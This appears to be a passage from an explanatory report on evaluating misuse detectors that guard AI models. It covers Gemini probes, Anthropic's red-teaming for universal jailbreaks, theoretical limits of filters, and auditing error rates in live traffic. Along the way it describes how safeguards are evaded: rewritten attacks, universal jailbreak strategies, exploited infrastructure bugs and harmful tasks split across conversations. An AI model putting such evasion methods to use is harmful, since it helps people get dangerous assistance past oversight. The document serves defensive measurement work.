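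The probe with the lowest miss rate, 3.94%, flagged 43.97% of harmless long prompts, so few services could use it at that threshold. But a low miss rate on rewritten attacks doesn't always bring so many false positives. The design in the fourth row uses the highest single-token value in deployment instead of the highest rolling mean. It missed about half as many rewritten attacks as the selected probe and flagged only slightly more long prompts. However, it flagged 12.75% of short, harmless security requests, compared with 6.71% for the selected probe, and most of those additional false positives would affect security professionals.

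In the test set that the researchers call "adaptive", every detector received the same 431 requests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack once, without feedback. An earlier version gave the rewriting model feedback over several rounds, but the researchers found this was not significantly better. A person who studies one detector's decisions for weeks may do better than either method. The figures are therefore closer to a miss rate for a single well-disguised attempt than to a persistent user's chance of success.

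Automated attackers can also exploit errors in the scoring. When the researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve the rewriting instructions, some early runs produced inputs that crashed the servers, and the scoring counted a missing response as a successful attack. They changed the scoring to count a missing response as a failed attack. Leaving such an error in place will overstate how often the detector fails.

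Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and they cite work arguing that doing so is extremely hard and perhaps impossible. Research has found that inputs optimised for the purpose can defeat many activation monitors. Google DeepMind still helped deploy probes for Gemini, and the researchers recommend combining them with measures that act on users rather than on single requests.

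### Anthropic's tests with human attackers

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues paid people to attack four versions of Anthropic's safeguards, a practice known as red-teaming. Testers received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and access to a guarded Claude model. They tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all eight questions. The largest reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign.

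Language models graded the answers by listing the key information in an unguarded model's answer to each question, then checking how much of it the tester had obtained. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. A strategy that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

The researchers divided the number of these vulnerabilities by the number of queries testers submitted. The 95% intervals below are not in the paper. They give the range of true rates that fits each count, assuming the vulnerabilities are rare and independent, so that their count follows a Poisson distribution.

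| System | Model guarded | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
| Final system, with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

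Every interval includes 15 per million, so all the systems could have that same true rate. The final system has the lowest measured rate, but finding one more vulnerability in it would have doubled that rate and put it above those of the two middle systems. If the final system and the last generation were equally strong, the final system would still have had at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities about 15% of the time.

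There is somewhat stronger evidence that the newer systems as a group are better. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If nothing had improved, there would be about a 4% chance of the previous generation having 13 or more of the 21 vulnerabilities. The true chance may be higher, because a tester who finds one strategy can submit variations of it, so the discoveries may not be independent.

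More testing would settle the comparison. If testers had sent ten times as many queries to the final system and found ten vulnerabilities, the interval would run from 2.4 to 9.3 per million queries, entirely below the last generation's.

The campaigns also differed in ways that the intervals don't account for. For the two cascades, including the final system, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones with their grading criteria. They also raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paid more for universal strategies and less for narrow ones, and added bonuses for detailed answers. The old questions and new rewards probably helped testers, so the results may understate how much the newer systems improved, though the replacement questions could have made the task easier or harder. The researchers doubt that the guarded model mattered much, because earlier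 Anthropic work had found that the classifiers largely determine how robust the whole system is.

Queries also differ in how much effort they take. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, or about 114 queries an hour, which is too many for each to have been carefully considered. If testers send many slight variations, the number of queries rises and the vulnerability rate falls, even though the system is no stronger.

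The researchers counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who had joined for free access to the model. This filter depends on the detector being tested. A detector that refuses more often will push more users above 5%, which adds their queries to the count and lowers the detector's vulnerability rate.

Even when vulnerabilities are very rare per query, a community of attackers can have a good chance of finding one. At 5.1 vulnerabilities per million queries, someone who submits 1,000 queries has about a 0.5% chance of finding one. A group that submits 198,000 has a 63% chance, and its members can share what they find.

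Testers attack the whole service, so they can find failures unrelated to how well the classifier recognises harm. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found during development and red-teaming that infrastructure bugs can create effective jailbreaks. Such bugs can make even a perfect classifier ineffective. A developer who tests a detector only on stored activations or saved conversations won't find them.

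### Hours, universality and lost capability

The number of vulnerabilities is a poor measure of how hard each was to find, so Anthropic also asked testers how long they had worked. On the last-generation system, testers spent an average of 27 hours on each of the four strategies that got answers to all eight questions. They spent 100 hours on the only such strategy for the exchange classifier. The average for all high-risk vulnerabilities was 33 hours on the two-classifier cascade, and the only one on the final system took 30 hours.

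The paper reports that the final system had the longest time to a first vulnerability. That comparison favours systems in which testers found few vulnerabilities, since the fastest of 13 testers will usually be quicker than a single tester. By average time, the final system did slightly worse than the cascade without probes.

The average time to discovery also leaves out testers who found nothing. If one tester succeeds after 30 hours and 50 others give up after 30 hours each, the average is still 30 hours. Dividing all testers' hours by the number of discoveries counts the failed attempts too. For the final system, that gives 1,736 hours per vulnerability, although with only one discovery the true figure could be as low as about 310.

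Someone planning a serious attack needs answers to many questions, so it matters whether a strategy for evading the detector is universal, meaning that it works on all of them. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, a user receives an average of 49 flags before the first success. Getting eight answers with eight separate strategies would therefore produce an average of 392 flags. A universal strategy would produce an average of 49, all before the first answer.

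Nobody in the bounty programme found a strategy that produced detailed enough answers to all eight questions on either cascade. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade without probes, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. A bounty that ends without a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists. This also applies to the final system's result, which comes from the same kind of programme.

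Evading a detector can also make the model less useful to the attacker. The researchers measured this by having Claude Opus 4 answer graduate-level multiple-choice science questions from GPQA Diamond, first normally and then under two attacks that had worked against the previous generation of safeguards. The last column shows the chance of getting five answers right in a row, assuming the answers are independent.

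| Condition | Accuracy | Five correct in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 74.2% | 22% |
| One attack | 49% | 2.8% |
| Another attack | 32.3% | 0.4% |

Guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, so one attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing, while the other left about half of it. An attacker who relied on either for a project with many steps would accumulate errors, possibly without noticing them. But the loss depends on the attack, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues expect that attackers can probably develop methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

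Multiple-choice accuracy is only a rough measure of how much a model would help an attacker with practical work, but it is still worth reporting beside the miss rate. A detector that misses 5% of attempts may protect better than one that misses 1% if evading the first lowers the model's accuracy to near chance and evading the second doesn't lower it.

### What the theory of strategic classification proves

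Testing can reveal weaknesses but cannot prove that none remain. Theorists have asked whether any detector could be safe from users who adapt. Their answers depend on what the detector can read, how much computation it can use and what a user must give up to change a request.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats adapting to a classifier as a game. A developer publishes a classifier, and each person knows how it works and can change their input before it is classified. Each change subtracts some amount from the person's payoff, and the developer also knows that amount. Acceptance adds 1 to the payoff and rejection subtracts 1, so a person will change a rejected input whenever a change that gets it accepted subtracts less than 2.

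Suppose every request has a number for how harmless it looks. Harmless requests start above 10 and harmful ones at 10 or below. Raising the number by one takes one unit of effort, and people will put in less than 2 units to get a request accepted. If the detector accepts everything from 10 up, people whose harmful requests start above 8 will raise them and get through. If the developer moves the threshold to 12, only requests that start above 10 can reach it with that much effort, so the detector makes no errors. But people whose harmless requests start between 10 and 12 now have to change them too. The developer's score in this example counts only accuracy, not this added burden, which in practice would fall on experts whose work resembles misuse.

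Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can learn a nearly optimal classifier when the cost of changing an input is separable. A separable cost is a value for the new input minus a value for the old one, or zero if the difference is negative. Their example of a cost is a spammer who defeats the purpose of a message by removing its link to malware. Attackers who disguise requests to Claude incur a similar cost when they lose capability.

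In experiments on review spam from a Brazilian social network, a classifier designed to account for gaming was more accurate than a standard one when there was even a little gaming. It remained more accurate when the estimate of the spammers' costs was somewhat wrong.

The proof assumes that the developer knows how much effort users need to reword a request and has representative labelled examples, and that every user responds optimally. Even under these assumptions, the best classifier may perform poorly. If rewording a harmful request takes no effort, moving the threshold cannot separate it from a harmless one, and even the optimal detector will make many errors.

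For costs in general, no efficient algorithm can always find a classifier whose accuracy is very close to the best possible, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even finding a local optimum, a classifier that no small change would improve, can take more than polynomial time unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal. Both results concern the hardest cases, so they don't imply that a particular detector works badly or that a developer can't find a useful one by ordinary training.

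The game also assumes that users know the classifier. Hardt and colleagues warn that a developer may not be able to keep it secret, because details can leak and outsiders can learn about it from its decisions.

### Limits on judging text alone

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider filters that judge what a model's input or output means. One of their arguments uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is permissible. The theorem assumes unlimited memory and inputs of any length, so it does not strictly apply to real computers. It also does not prevent a filter from judging many ordinary programs correctly. The researchers cite virus detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

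Another of their theorems does apply to text of limited length. It concerns a filter that reads only the model's output and a recipient who may understand that output in a way the filter can't. If the model can follow any instruction about how to express its answer, any harmless-looking output might carry a harmful meaning for someone. A filter that must block every output that could have a harmful meaning therefore has to block either all outputs or none.

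This theorem assumes that the model carries out such instructions perfectly and that the filter must rule out every possible hidden meaning, however unlikely. In practice, models make mistakes and operators can accept some risk. The theorem doesn't cover a detector that reads the request and reply together, because the request may reveal how to interpret the reply. Anthropic moved to exchange classifiers partly for this reason. Glukhov and colleagues did not consider methods that read a model's internal representations, though they expect reliability guarantees to be hard to establish for those too.

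A user can split a harmful task into harmless parts and ask about each in a separate conversation. Each answer is permissible, and the harm appears only when the user puts them together. Even a probe that classified every exchange correctly would let all the parts through.

To get harmful help by splitting a request across several exchanges, a user has to know which parts to ask for and how to combine them. The answers may add little for users who already know this, and other users may be unable to use them. The possibility of splitting requests means that even perfect judgement of single exchanges cannot guarantee safety, but it does not establish how much harm people can do this way. Evidence collected across a whole account may reveal some of that harm.

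### When a filter has less computing power than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The main theorem assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model and, while the filter is in use, can't read the model's weights or internal workings. It also assumes that harmless prompts are varied enough, and that some calculations take a set amount of time that no shortcut or extra processor can reduce. Cryptographers widely believe that such calculations exist, but nobody has proved it.

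Under these assumptions, a prompt can carry a meaning that the model has time to extract but a faster filter doesn't. A developer could give the filter as much computation as the model, but would then lose the computational saving that made a separate filter worthwhile, and would need a way to ensure that the filter itself was safe.

Ball and colleagues also prove a version for filters that may be more powerful than the model, as long as they run in polynomial time. This version assumes the model cooperates with malicious users, using either a shared secret or a published key, and relies on more standard cryptographic assumptions.

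For filters that read outputs, there is a proof that a model's harmful answers can be indistinguishable from safe ones, even to a filter that runs for longer than the model. The proof uses the same kind of slow calculation and defines harm as something neither the model nor the filter can check directly. An output filter can work well when harm is easy to recognise in the text, so the result matters most for answers whose consequences are hard to foresee. A further theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them, assuming that a form of watermarking can survive the rewriting.

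These are all existence proofs that some model and some prompts defeat every filter of a given kind. They do not show that Claude or Gemini behaves like that model, or that most harmful requests escape detection. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses that first looked artificial have led to real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million in a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform.

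The main theorem assumes that the filter can't read the model's internals, so it doesn't rule out a reliable probe. If the model extracts a hidden meaning, its activations may represent that meaning, but the theorem doesn't show that they will, or that a small classifier could recognise it. A probe that reads activations only during the request could also miss the meaning because the model hasn't worked it out yet, in which case a probe that keeps reading during the reply might still detect it.

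### When imperfect detection still protects

Developers can accept all of these theorems and still defend their detectors. They can argue that safeguards protect people by making misuse harder, slower and more likely to be discovered, even if someone can always get through eventually. Glukhov and colleagues similarly want developers to treat harmful output as a security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring, since security engineers already manage many problems that have no complete solution.

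The value of making a system harder to defeat depends on who is trying to defeat it. Suppose 1,000 people want a harmful answer. 900 will give up after an hour, 90 will work for up to ten hours, and 10 will work for as long as it takes. A system that takes 30 hours to defeat stops 990 of them. If the remaining 10 work for a well-funded weapons programme, the system has stopped the least dangerous people. If any of the 10 publishes the method, the other 990 can defeat the system in less than 30 hours.

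Delaying attackers helps most if the developer uses the time to respond. Ming and colleagues' system, for example, can update a text classifier within a day. An attacker who spends 30 hours finding a strategy gains much less if it works for one day than if it works for a year. But the developer has to notice the strategy first, which is hardest when it produces no flags.

An attacker's risk of discovery depends strongly on the detector's miss rate. At a miss rate of 2%, an attacker is flagged an average of 49 times before the first success. At the selected Gemini probe's miss rate on rewritten attacks, the average is only 1.4, and many honest security engineers would be flagged more often than that in a week. A detector with a high miss rate therefore also gives the developer less evidence for identifying the people who got through.

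Like rapid updates, these protections work best against misuse that requires many answers, because each answer is another chance to catch the user, and closing the account stops the model's help to that user.

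## Estimating errors in live traffic

Live traffic, unlike a test set, has no labels, so the developer must estimate both error rates from the few exchanges that people can review. False positives are much easier to estimate because each one is flagged and the user may complain. A missed harmful exchange is not flagged, and the user who got the answer has no reason to report it.

User complaints are evidence that false positives happen, but they don't measure how often. In its coverage of Fable 5's launch, Tech Jacks Solutions wrote that software developers had reported the classifier reacting to routine backend and configuration requests, but it had no figures for how many. Users also can't complain about an intervention they don't notice. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards against requests about developing frontier language models made answers worse without telling the user. The programmer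 Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's explanation that hidden safeguards could be narrower and cause very few false positives. While the safeguards were hidden, affected users had no way to dispute that claim. Anthropic then made the safeguards visible and called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff".

### What a flag rate shows

In shadow deployment, a detector runs on live traffic but its flags have no effect on users. The developer can measure how many exchanges it would flag and compare it with the current detector on the same traffic. Reviewers can also read complete replies that a detector might have cut off if it could block them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured their final system's 0.05% flag rate this way. The method can't show how users would react to being blocked, such as by rewording their requests, because the detector being tested doesn't block anything.

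A shadow deployment shows how often a detector flags traffic, but someone has to read flagged exchanges to estimate the false positive rate. In the earlier example, a service has 10 million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and the detector flags 90 harmful exchanges and 5,000 harmless ones. The developer sees only the total of 5,090 flags. If reviewers label a random 500 of them, they will find about 9 harmful exchanges. The 95% confidence interval for the total number of false positives is then about 4,900 to 5,050, so the false positive rate is close to 0.05%. At five minutes each, the reviews take about 42 hours.

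Without such reviews, a change in the flag rate is hard to interpret. If attackers sent this service another 5,000 harmful requests and the detector caught 90% of them, the flag rate would nearly double, from 0.05% to about 0.10%, even though neither error rate had changed.

The flag rate also depends on whether it counts sessions or exchanges. Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of early Fable 5 sessions. Suppose that every session had 20 exchanges and exactly 5% of sessions had a fallback. The detector would have flagged 0.25% of all exchanges if it flagged one in each of those sessions, and 5% if it flagged all 20.

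### How many unflagged exchanges to read

The example detector also missed 10 harmful exchanges. An unflagged exchange picked at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of being one of them. If p is that chance, the chance of finding at least one in n picks is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/p, or 3 million, though 2.6 million are enough if reviewers never read the same exchange twice. Three million reviews of five minutes each would take 250,000 hours, about a year's work for 125 people. Even then, the total would remain uncertain. If reviewers read 3 million different exchanges and found one that was harmful, the detector could have missed anywhere from 1 to about 16.

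Reviewers can find missed exchanges with much less work by starting with unflagged exchanges that scored just below the threshold. Suppose that 8 of the 10 missed exchanges are among the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged ones. Each pick from that group then has an 8 in 100,000 chance of being a missed exchange, so about 37,500 picks are enough. Reviewing them would still take around 3,100 hours.

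This sample is biased, because reviewers have deliberately looked where harm is most common. They would find about 3 harmful exchanges in 37,500, and applying that proportion to all 10 million would give 800 misses instead of 10. To correct the bias, the developer weights each harmful exchange by the inverse of its chance of being chosen. If πᵢ is that chance for exchange i:

estimated misses = Σᵢ 1/πᵢ, summing over the harmful exchanges found

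Reviewers read 37.5% of the high-scoring group, so each harmful exchange they find there counts as 1/0.375, or about 2.67. Finding three gives an estimate of 8 harmful exchanges in the whole group.

The estimate leaves out the other two missed exchanges, which had low scores. To include such cases, reviewers must also read some of the remaining 9.9 million. If they read 30,000 of these, each harmful exchange they find will count as 330. More than 99% of the time they will find none and the estimate will stay at 8, but occasionally they will find one and it will jump to 338. The estimates average to the correct 10, but any single one may be far off.

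The developer should therefore report an upper limit as well. If reviewers find no harmful exchanges in n chosen at random, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. If they find none in 30,000, there could still be up to 990 misses among the low-scoring exchanges. If the detector caught 90 harmful exchanges, the estimated false negative rate is 8 out of 98, or about 8%, but the true rate could be as high as about 92%.

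Low-scoring misses are often forms of harm that the detector doesn't recognise, so its scores are a poor guide to finding them. In a cascade like Anthropic's, the text classifier never runs on the 94.5% of traffic that the probe doesn't escalate. A developer could run it on a random 1% of that traffic (94,500 of every 10 million exchanges) and have people read the exchanges it scores highest. This takes far less work than having people read the whole sample, but it won't find harm that both detectors miss.

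### What account records add

Some harm doesn't show in any single exchange. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a company that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps it advertised as fully human. In two weeks, these characters talked to at least 25,000 users. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the company made money from it. A reviewer reading randomly chosen exchanges would have marked them harmless, so the estimated false negative rate would have left out the whole operation.

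Account records can also help explain a flag. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, along with all related exchanges. The proposed research would have altered how the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spreads and evades immunity. Such work can support vaccine development or make the virus more dangerous. Investigators became more concerned when they learned that the work was to take place at a military research institute, although the application suggested that the researchers were civilians. Dustin Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

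In another case Anthropic reported, the classifier didn't block a user who had Claude Opus 5 draft a grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable immune defences. Anthropic explains that the research was dual-use and explicitly aimed at weakening the virus. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, and login records linked it to accounts that Anthropic had already banned. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors*, the work raised no alarm at first and the account's origin drew attention to it. Anthropic's own report doesn't say what investigators noticed first.

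Anthropic banned the accounts in all five of its biology cases, but it writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Correct flags and misses in these cases therefore have to be judged against the policy, not by intent. In two cases about toxins, the classifier let most of the work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from getting help with known weapons. Those exchanges were not false negatives under that policy, but they would be under one that covered new toxins.

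Error rates for a developer's best-protected models can also leave out harmful use of other models. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals, all on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are in Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic credits its classifiers with keeping this work off its stronger models and estimates that Claude's help was mainly clerical.

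Developers can use investigations to estimate how often a detector misses harm if they record how each case came to light. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources as origins of cases. Suppose tips from partners lead to 20 harmful exchanges, and the detector had flagged 15 of them. The estimated detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 91%. The calculation must exclude cases that began with a flag, because the detector caught all of them. Whether partners report an exchange must also be unrelated to its detector score. If partners mostly notice crude attacks, which are easier to detect, the estimate will be too high.

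A list of banned accounts usually mixes these routes. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had found through automated safeguards and investigations and banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It used the findings to expand its probe detections. Such a list is useful for finding gaps in a detector, but the share of listed accounts that the detector flagged would overstate its detection rate.

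### Reviewers who disagree

All these estimates depend on the reviewers' labels. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless exchange in 1,000 as harmful, a random sample of 3 million will produce about 3,000 false misses and only 3 real ones. The high-scoring sample would produce about 37 false misses and 3 real ones. A second specialist should therefore check every exchange that the first marks as harmful. Reviewers also overlook harm, which the developer can measure by mixing known harmful exchanges into the queue. If reviewers recognise 80% of them, the developer should divide the estimated number of misses by 0.8.

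Simple agreement between reviewers can look better than it is. Suppose that two reviewers read the same 1,000 exchanges, each marks 20 as harmful, and they both mark the same 10. They agree on 98% of the exchanges, but almost all of that comes from the ones that neither marked. Of the 30 that at least one of them marked, they agree on only a third. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

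κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two reviewers marked exchanges independently, they would agree 96.08% of the time, so κ is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Dual-use requests rarely reveal intent, so reviewers will probably agree more often if they judge whether the policy prohibits an answer than if they guess what the user wanted.

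### Traffic that nobody can review

Some business customers have zero data retention, meaning the developer does not keep their requests or replies after processing them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's staff can't read this content even when a detector flags it, and that its existing checks assess each interaction separately. OpenAI has developed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions and gives staff only the type and severity of a risk. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that early customers were testing it in August.

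Anthropic announced a similar system in September. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes keeping the data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Alerts go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The customer therefore has to provide the reviewers.

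These systems may catch harm that spreads across many exchanges, but the developer won't know whether an alert was correct unless the customer shares the content. OpenAI's customers can share it when they appeal. They have most reason to appeal when the detector was wrong, so appeals will overstate the share of flags that are false positives. The developer still knows how many exchanges the detector flagged, and there can't be more false positives than that, but it has no such limit for missed harm.

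An audit of retained traffic may not represent customers who don't allow retention. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) lists banks, healthcare providers and law firms among those that could not accept retention. A detector might wrongly flag a hospital's requests far more often than other customers', and the audit wouldn't reveal this because it would include none of the hospital's requests. The developer can't assume these accounts are free of misuse either. Anthropic told customers that some of the misuse it had seen involved stolen business credentials and was hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

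Storing prompts can also discourage outside testing. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators withheld their private test prompts from Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored them.

### Blocked users who leave

A detector's false positive rate can fall because the people it wrongly blocks stop using the service. Suppose biologists send 10,000 harmless requests a month and the detector flags 10% of them, while other users send a million harmless requests and it flags 0.05%. If the biologists all leave, the overall false positive rate falls from about 0.15% to 0.05%, even though the detector hasn't changed.

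| | Biologists' requests | False positives | Overall false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone leaves | 10,000 | 1,500 | 0.15% |
| After half the biologists leave | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.10% |

The overall rate falls by a third even though the detector treats every group as before. Complaints would probably fall too. The developer can detect this by reporting each group's rate separately and checking whether wrongly blocked users stay as active as similar users who were not blocked.

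Harmful users also leave. After Anthropic banned the accounts in the chikungunya case, the operator regained access within days and began sending biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. When such requests move to another company, the first company's detector flags and misses fewer of them, even though the harmful work may continue.

### When the protected model changes

A probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations. A new model produces different activations for the same request, so the old weights may give meaningless scores. A text classifier can still be used with the new model, but that model may write replies unlike those the classifier was trained on. Cunningham and colleagues did their earlier experiments with a probe on Claude Sonnet 4's activations, then used a probe on Sonnet 4.5's activations to guard that model.

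A probe can be retrained without new labels from people. For the Sonnet 4 probe, the researchers used a text classifier's scores as the training labels, which worked about as well as the labels from their synthetic data. Training on more than about a quarter of the available exchanges brought no improvement. A probe trained this way may learn the text classifier's mistakes, so people still need to label the exchanges used to test it.

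The threshold needs resetting too. Suppose the scores of harmless exchanges, before the sigmoid, follow a bell curve and the threshold is 3.29 standard deviations above their average, which gives a false positive rate of 0.05%. If the new model raises all these scores by half a standard deviation, the rate rises to 0.26%, and the detector wrongly flags about 26,000 of every 10 million harmless exchanges instead of 5,000. Raising the threshold by the same amount restores the old rate, but the detector will then miss more harmful exchanges if their scores have not risen.

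Before release, the developer can run stored requests through the new model and use the detector's scores to set a provisional threshold. If the detector reads replies, the new model has to generate new ones, because the old replies may differ in style and detail. The developer can then check the flag rate with a shadow deployment on early traffic. Reviewers also have to start a new audit of unflagged exchanges, because the old estimate of misses was for a different model and detector.

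### Figures to publish

An outsider needs to know what a developer counts as an error. In its documentation for Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Taken literally, this excludes harmless requests that the classifier is meant to block as a safety margin. Anthropic's August post about Fable 5's biology classifier counted such requests as false positives. A developer could lower its published false positive rate by switching from the broader definition to the narrower one.

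The table lists what an outsider would need, with invented figures based on the service above.

| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Period, model and detector versions, and unit counted | One month, one version of each, 10 million exchanges |
| Policy and definition of a false positive | Any harmless exchange flagged, including those in a safety margin |
| Number of flags and what happened next | 5,090, all passed to a weaker model |
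| Harmful exchanges in a random sample of flags | 9 of 500 |
| False positive rate for each group | 0.045% for ordinary requests, 5% for biology and security |
| Unflagged exchanges read, and harmful ones found | 3 of 37,500 with high scores, 0 of 30,000 others |
| Estimated misses, with an upper limit | 8, and possibly about 1,000 |
| Agreement between reviewers | κ = 0.49 |
| Traffic that nobody could review | A further 2 million exchanges |
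| Tests against people trying to get past the detector | 1 serious vulnerability in 200,000 queries and 1,700 hours |
| Changes since the last report | New threshold, same policy |

Cunningham and colleagues published several figures for their final system, including the period, the model, the flag rate and the amount of red-teaming. But outsiders can't calculate the system's precision without a review of the flagged exchanges. Publishing miss rates for each kind of harm could show attackers where the detector is weakest, so a developer might give those rates to an independent auditor and publish only the totals.
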